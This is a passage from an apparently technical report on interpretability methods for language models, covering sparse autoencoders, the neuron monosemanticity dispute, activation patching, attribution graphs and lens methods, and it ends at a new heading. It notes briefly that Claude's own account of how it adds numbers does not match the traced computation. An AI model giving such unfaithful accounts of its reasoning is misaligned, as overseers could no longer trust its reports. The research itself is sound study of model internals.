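Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with red as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), and later layers read each one independently. A red square has the activation (1, 1). An autoencoder can describe this as one unit of red plus one unit of square, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If it has room for a "red square" feature that points halfway between the two, it can use √2 units of that feature, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. When red squares are common in the data, training will favour the combined feature.

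An autoencoder feature for red squares would look excellent, because it would be active exactly when the text mentioned red squares, a label would predict its activity almost perfectly, and the reconstruction would have no extra error. But the model has no step that deals with red squares as such. The list of features would also mislead anyone studying colour, because the autoencoder's "red" feature would stay at 0 for red squares.

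Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, list sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain that predicted emotional situations, because they tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Searching a list of features can lead to the same mistake. If an unrelated feature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeming to match a given concept, a search through 16,384 features will turn up about 16 false matches.

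One possible explanation for the results on random networks is that the text itself already has the right structure. Most words and topics are absent from any one sentence, and a random network may preserve this sparsity. Its features would then reflect the structure of language, not a learned procedure. A commenter in the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, who sides with Gao, replies that researchers had trained autoencoders on random weights before and that this is no reason to think the field went astray. The commenter has a point, because some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but the usual summary scores are not enough to identify them.

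The method also assumes that each feature is a single direction, but the networks that learned to add on a clock face arranged numbers in circles, which take two dimensions. Anthropic considers this manageable because most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions. It thinks researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if linearity itself failed, meaning that features didn't add up and scale as the formula for *h* requires.

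Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. One obvious alternative is a random network. Researchers can also test a feature by intervening on it, since changing a feature that the model uses should change later computation in a predictable way.

Other remedies change what the second network learns from. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input, so the transcoder's features must at least reproduce what that part of the model does. Researchers use transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace an output back to its causes. Transcoders can go wrong too, as they do in a toy model from a 2025 study listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has tried splitting up a model's weights instead of its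 activations. This ties the parts more closely to the model, because the weights are what training produced.

### The dispute over neurons

All these methods assume that a network's own neurons are too tangled to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, challenges that assumption. It argues that researchers misread the early examples that persuaded them of superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find.

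*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) says that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both have in common. In another circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of that form.

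The last layer of Inception v1 had almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for different cars. Superposition would instead predict neurons that mix unrelated things.

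A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Two projects from 2023 had found neurons much less interpretable. The median neuron in Anthropic's project scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found at best about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

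Cammarata presents the percentage as a rough indication and acknowledges that it depends on how jobs are counted and how many weak activations are included. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, which is still two jobs per neuron. Cammarata also defines a job broadly. One neuron learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably call that two jobs.

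The company's more systematic follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others, although the team acknowledges that some are genuinely polysemantic.

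They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations after switching it off | 73% of the recoverable damage repaired |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens |

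The simulation is the most impressive of these results, because it shows that the description captures much of the neuron's role in the model. The 95% figure is less impressive because random text seldom mentions Colorado, for example, so even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would do well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. On the scaling curve assumed earlier, the 2.9% rise would take a loss of 2.0 to about 2.06, which corresponds to training with roughly a third of the computation. This degradation is much smaller than Bushnaq estimated for a single autoencoder, though the two figures come from different models.

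Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. Arora and Wu were on the AxBench side of the argument about steering.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Evangelist. This neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John", which an automated description of its inputs doesn't mention.

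Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the John neuron passes the test even though its inputs have nothing else in common. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

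*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is much the same weakness that autoencoders have. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and using them requires no additional training.

Critics have objected more to what people conclude from this work than to the individual findings. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because someone might know what every neuron responds to and still not know how hundreds of thousands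 of them together produce an answer. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques would work on their unpublished architectures.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

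The most detailed objection so far concerns numbers. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
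| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold. According to the same analysis, Goodfire excluded from its pruning one expert that is active for every token. When that expert was included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before the neurons received them.

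This evidence shows that even if each neuron had only one function, that alone would not provide a short explanation. An account of one token that lists 286,000 neurons is closer to a complete trace of the forward pass than to an understanding of it. The evidence does not show that individual neurons have more than one function, and inneratom-ai has yet to publish its planned test of the 90% claim.

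Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. The residual stream also needs much more compression. In GPT-2 Small, 36,864 neurons across twelve layers all write into a stream of 768 numbers, so their vectors have to overlap. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need autoencoders, or something better, for the residual stream.

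## Tracing which parts of the network cause an output

Researchers mainly use interventions to find out which neurons, features or larger components produced a particular answer. The basic intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

### Copying an activation between two runs

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the method with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the part of the network that supplies the city, a researcher takes three steps:

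1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save one activation, such as the output of one layer at one token.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum sentence and note the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, put the saved activation in the corresponding place, and let the run continue.

If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied activation probably contained what the model needed to choose the city. The researcher repeats this for every layer and token to map where the information is at each stage.

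Let *z* be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is

effect = *z*(Colosseum, patched) − *z*(Colosseum),

and dividing it by *z*(Eiffel Tower) − *z*(Colosseum) gives its share of the full difference between the two sentences. With invented numbers:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | *z* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colosseum | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Eiffel Tower | 15 | 9 | 6 |
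| Colosseum, patched | 13 | 12 | 1 |

The effect is 1 − (−4) = 5 and the full difference is 10, so this one activation accounts for half of it.

Probabilities would misrepresent how much each part contributes. Suppose four parts of the network each raise *z* by 2.5. If the model chose only between the two cities, the probability of "Paris" would go from 2% to 18%, 73%, 97% and almost 100%. The second part would seem over three times as important as the first, although they contribute equally. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends logit differences because most effects add up in logits. The difference is also unaffected by any part that raises both cities' logits equally.

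The choice of the second prompt matters too. Some experiments add random noise to the input instead of changing the landmark. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that this noise can put the model into states that did not occur in training, whereas the input is still an ordinary sentence when only the landmark changes.

The direction of the copy also affects the result. Suppose either of two components can supply "Paris" on its own when the sentence names the Eiffel Tower, but neither supplies a city when it names an unknown building. Copying one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the other run is enough to produce "Paris". Copying it in the opposite direction doesn't change the answer, because the untouched component still supplies the city. The first experiment shows that each component is sufficient for the answer, and the second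 shows that neither is necessary, so a researcher needs both.

In 2022 Wang and colleagues used interventions like these to describe how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Each attention layer has several heads, which move information between tokens separately. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, John. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then attend to the other name and copy it to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts "Mary".

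This was one of the first circuits described in a language model. An attention head may do many unrelated things in other texts, so researchers can know which heads matter for one task without knowing what those heads represent.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, follow the computation through features instead of whole components. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the output of the feed-forward networks from that layer onwards. They then replace all the feed-forward networks with the transcoder to get a more readable copy of the model, called the replacement model. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token.

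On its own, the replacement model is not very accurate. The best version for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, the team therefore adds error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output at every layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each other token) at their values from the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the original output because the team built in these corrections, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

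The graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and candidate output. The link from a feature *s* to a later feature *t* has the strength

*A*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> = *a*<sub>*s*</sub> · *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*s*</sub> is how active *s* is and *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> is how strongly one unit of it pushes *t* up or down. With attention fixed, the links into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for naming a capital, and 1 from an error term. Five sixths of its input then has a readable source. The trail of the remaining sixth ends there, because error terms have no incoming links.

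Even a short prompt can produce millions of links between nodes. The team scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths and removes the nodes with the lowest scores. Typically, a tenth of the nodes remain and the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the team's completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered the score to 0.58. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

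The resulting graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original, so the team tests it by changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also linked Dallas directly to Austin, so the model apparently uses a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

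Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically and found that the influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The corrected copy and the original responded fairly similarly one layer after a change, but their responses differed much more in later layers. The checks in individual case studies are also somewhat lenient, because the team usually tried an intervention at several depths and used the depth with the largest effect.

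### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The addition example from the start of this report is the clearest case, because researchers can test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. In the graph for 36 + 59, early features pick out several properties of each number, including its last digit and its approximate size. One path combines "about 36" with "about 60" to get a sum near 92. Another path has intermediate precision. A third combines a first number ending in 6 with a second ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The answer is 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

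The features that recognise a pair of digits, such as 6 and 9, work like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs them because a single feature can't detect a sum directly. Its input is one contribution from the first number, *u*(*a*), plus one from the second, *v*(*b*), and a constant *c*. For any such feature,

[*u*(1) + *v*(4) + *c*] + [*u*(2) + *v*(3) + *c*] = [*u*(1) + *v*(3) + *c*] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4) + *c*].

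If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore detects particular pairs first and combines them in a later step.

To test the graph, the team set groups of features in Claude to the negative of their normal values:

| Suppressed features | Result |
| --- | --- |
| First number ends in 6 | Last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact, answer 98 |
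| Second number ends in 9 | Answer 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | Size path suppressed, last-digit path intact |
| The pair 6 and 9 | Answers spread over a range of 5 |

The first and third rows are good evidence that the paths are largely separate. The experiments support this division into two kinds of path better than they support any detailed account of how the model produces the last digit. One such account fits the 98 but not the 91. If a model that lost the 6 added 9 to itself, it would get a last digit of 8, but by the same reasoning a model that lost the 9 should answer 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

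The same features are also active outside arithmetic problems. In a list of references, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959. The features for 6 and 9 were active again, and when Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with features for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Claude explained that it had carried the 1 in a conversation rather than after a bare sum, so the team also traced the answer in the conversation. They found the same kinds of features. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped the calculation separately. The strongest evidence against Claude's account is that features for approximate size affect the answer, but Claude didn't mention them. The possibility that the model also carries a 1 somewhere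 is harder to rule out, because the graph leaves part of the computation unexplained.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the team believes it has found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. According to Anthropic, understanding one graph takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

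Some graphs fail because too many of their nodes are error terms. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can be decisive. Claude has features that make it decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. Explaining why Claude made something up about a person may therefore require explaining why a feature was inactive.

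The method's largest omission is attention. It copies the attention patterns from the original run, so it can't explain why the model attended to some words and not others. In one prompt, the narrator mentions Aunt Sally and later writes "Aunt" again, and Claude continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to such questions. A head gives each pair of tokens a score that depends on both of their residual streams. If the features at the token doing the looking have strengths *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, and those at the token it looks at have strengths *b*<sub>*j*</sub>, the score is approximately

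score = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub> *b*<sub>*j*</sub> *m*<sub>*ij*</sub>,

where *m*<sub>*ij*</sub> measures how well that pair of features matches for that head. Researchers can then list the pairs that contribute most. For Aunt Sally, the heads were looking for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what these heads could see at "Sally", Claude wrote generic aunts' names instead.

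The team also used the extension to study how Claude says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One group of heads responds when the stated colour and the fruit match, and another responds when they don't. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads changed "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help Claude check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The team had expected Claude to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this.

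A list of feature pairs explains a head's score for one token, but the head divides its attention among all the tokens, so a full explanation also has to cover why the others received less. Researchers still have to look for that by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which a head compares tokens into a few interpretable parts. The tools have also spread beyond Anthropic. For example, *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and building the graphs.

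### Does a model plan its rhymes?

Graphs have also changed what researchers believe about planning. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise each line of a poem until it needed a rhyme. But when it followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "starving rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the lines ended in the added word. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

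A probe can sometimes predict a future word from an activation even when the model hasn't planned that word. For example, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, but its future words are easy to predict. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes places in the network where a probe can predict the coming rhyme from places where swapping the activation changes the rhyme.

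Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. An internal representation of the planned word must cause the model to write both that word and a context that suits it. They call the first forward planning and the second backward planning.

Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is", where it should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably did so. Its features for "accountant", called planning features, activated others that promote "an". In models that got the article wrong, multiplying the planning features by five greatly improved performance on words that need "an". Most of this benefit disappeared when the researchers froze all the other features, so the planning features work largely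 by changing other features.

Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since even the best model rhymed only about 60% of the time without interference. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the new line and compared the remaining words with those in the original line. The new words suited the new rhyme no better than the original ones did. The Qwen models mostly seem to start the line without regard to the rhyme and retrieve it near the end.

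This doesn't contradict the finding about Claude, which is a different model. But the evidence that Claude adapts the middle of its lines comes mainly from individual examples, and nobody has reported the same quantitative test on Claude. *What's the plan?* (2026) also uses steering, and finds evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

### Activations the model would never produce

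All this evidence depends on interventions, which can mislead by putting the network into a state that no text would produce. Some experiments on Claude multiplied features by as much as 15. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three common intervention methods, including inserting autoencoder reconstructions, and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural range.

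Their small worked example shows why this matters. A network reads four numbers, (*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub>), and has three units, each of which outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75*h*<sub>1</sub> + 0.25*h*<sub>2</sub> + 0.5*h*<sub>4</sub> − 0.5
- unit 2: *h*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5
- unit 3: *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub> − *h*<sub>4</sub>

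The network answers A if the three outputs add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. Inputs of each class produce two possible activations. A researcher tries to change the answer from B to A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
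| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is never active for a real input. If the researcher moves that edited activation to the nearest mixture of real A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units output 0 and the answer goes back to B. The researcher might therefore be wrong to conclude from the edits that the added direction is how the network represents A.

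Some unnatural activations are harmless. Later layers may not use the unusual part, or the change may be too small to affect any decision. Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones. They propose keeping edited activations close to real ones that have the same properties. In a synthetic task, this reduced the measured divergence from 0.043 to 0.024, while the share of edits with the intended result fell only from 98.1% to 97.7%. Nobody knows yet how well this works in a large language model.

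### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, a later one often compensates for part of the loss. Suppose an attention head directly adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.5. Other components have made up for the remaining 1.5, so the experiment measures only a quarter of the head's direct contribution.

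This self-repair is common but incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for every head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens. The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but removing them still made a small, noticeable difference. Part of this compensation may come from late feed-forward layers that reduce the score of the most likely token, which *The Hydra Effect* also describes, rather than from a backup system. If a removed head no longer raises that score, these layers reduce it less, so removing the head seems to have a smaller effect.

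Kamath and colleagues probably met the same problem with Aunt Sally. They had to change 3% to 10% of all heads to stop Claude from repeating the name, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. Freezing the rest of the network this way gives a better estimate of what a component contributes, but it puts the network into a state it wouldn't reach by itself.

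### Dormant pathways

Researchers often copy only part of an activation, namely its component along one direction. Suppose *v* is a direction of length 1, and two activations *h*<sub>*A*</sub> and *h*<sub>*B*</sub> have components *p*<sub>*A*</sub> and *p*<sub>*B*</sub> along it. Patching from *A* into *B* gives

*h*<sub>*B*</sub> + (*p*<sub>*A*</sub> − *p*<sub>*B*</sub>) *v*.

Distributed alignment search can find *v* by training the direction so that the patched model gives the outputs that a proposed algorithm predicts. The share of patches that produce the predicted output is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

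Makelov and colleagues warn that such a search can create the pathway it appears to find. Their toy network turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results, so its output is always *x*. The first number has no effect and the second is always 0, so only the third carries the signal. For input 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from the run for input 5 changes the activation to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if that direction carried the signal, but the patch produces it by making the second number nonzero, which no real input does.

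They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, in the circuit for sentences about Mary and John. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that no preference remained on average.

| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole feed-forward activation in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
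| The same, without the part later layers can't read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the whole feed-forward activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, yet one direction inside it seemed to control almost half of that preference. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part that later layers can't read, as in the toy network. The direction in the residual stream kept much more of its effect under a comparable test, so the method can also find real pathways.

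Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that the third number in the toy network also fails the test of removing the unreadable part, even though it obviously carries the signal. After the removal, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Activations in real networks will nearly always vary in ways that later layers ignore, so the test would reject many good explanations. They also consider an interchange-intervention accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find anything, since their own studies reach around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this last objection, arguing that a single component that consistently removes half of the preference matters because three of them together would change the answer.

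This reflects a disagreement about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it lets people predict and control the model through interventions. By that standard, a pathway that responds to an edit is a fact about the network, even if the model never uses it on ordinary text. Someone who only wants to steer the model may need nothing more, but a developer who wants to know why it gave a certain answer needs to know which pathways were active at the time.

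Prediction may be a sufficient standard even for that developer, if the interventions are varied enough. If the layer-8 network carried the position of the names, copying its whole activation should have a large effect, but the observed effect was −8%. The explanation looks good only when it is tested with the kind of patch that the search was trained to make.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that when researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole. In the toy network, the difference between the activations for inputs 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), which splits as follows:

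| Part of the difference | Effect on the output |
| --- | --- |
| (2, 2, 0) | 4 |
| (2, −2, 0) | −4 |
| (0, 0, 4) | 4 |
| Whole: (4, 0, 4) | 4 |

The first two parts cancel in every real run. Copying only the first has an effect because the second, which would have cancelled it, isn't copied. Copying one part of an activation can have a larger effect than copying the whole activation if the rest has the opposite effect, so a larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates a concept better.

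This happens often in practice. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction in the activation just before the output had three times as much effect on the model's judgement of a film review as copying the whole activation. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so the search favours such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the search to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Inside the network, searches using the usual objective even found directions with an effect at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

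## Translating activations into words

Reading an attribution graph takes a person hours, and someone has to label its features first. Several methods avoid this work by turning an activation directly into words. Some produce a ranked list of single tokens, while others produce a paragraph of English or an answer to a question.

### The logit lens

The simplest method, the logit lens, takes the step that turns a model's final residual stream into token probabilities and applies it to the residual stream *h* of an earlier layer, as though the layers in between didn't exist:

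readout = softmax(*W*<sub>*U*</sub> norm(*h*)).

Here norm rescales the vector, *W*<sub>*U*</sub> is the table of learned vectors for all the tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

*J-Space* (2026) tries this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. At first the readout contains only vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

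The logit lens works best in late layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector near the end is already close to its final form. Earlier layers may represent the same concept in a different direction, and the lens often produces gibberish there.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a way to correct for this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, insert a matrix *J* before the output step:

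readout = softmax(*W*<sub>*U*</sub> norm(*J h*)).

The matrix describes how the final layer responds to small changes in the earlier one. If someone raises one number in *h* very slightly and lets the run continue, the numbers in the final layer shift a little too, at that token and at later ones. The size of each shift relative to the original change is a derivative, and a table of such derivatives is called a Jacobian. For GPT-2 Small it would have 768 rows and 768 columns. The team calculates these tables on 1,000 prompts and averages them:

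*J* = average, over prompts and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*, of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*t*</sub>.

Each layer has its own *J*. If *J* leaves every vector unchanged, the formula is the logit lens again.

Averaging separates what an activation generally inclines the model to say from what it contributes to one particular answer. Suppose that in a prompt about legs, a small push along the direction for spiders raises the logit of "eight" by 3 and that of "spider" by only 0.5. From this prompt alone, the direction would seem to mean "eight". But if the push raises "eight" by 3 only in the 5 of the 1,000 prompts about a spider's number of legs, and raises "spider" by 0.5 in the 300 where the model could mention a spider, the average effect is 0.015 on "eight" and 0.15 on "spider". The lens therefore ranks "spider" higher.

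An older method, the tuned lens, also uses one matrix per layer but trains it to match the model's eventual output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the unspoken steps leading to it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda suggests why. A matrix trained for prediction captures everything that usually follows from a concept, including conclusions that later layers have not yet reached. A derivative measures the response to a change too small to trigger that further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation currently contains.

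For the sentence about webs, the Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of Gemma, before the word appears in the logit lens at all.

### Following a calculation

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. They then checked how highly the lens ranked 21, 42 and 49 at each depth. None of the three ranked high in roughly the first third of the network. Their ranks then rose together until 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through. The next result, 42, followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached first place only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which the intermediate results affected the answer.

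The lens can also detect a calculation unrelated to the text a model is writing. The team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven".

Neither example shows how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. It might carry digits, or it might combine a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 + 59, and the readout could look the same either way. Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and puts the Jacobian lens firmly in the first group. The lens can still rule out some algorithms, such as recalling a memorised answer to the whole expression, which would not require the intermediate values 21 and 42.

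### Swapping one word for another

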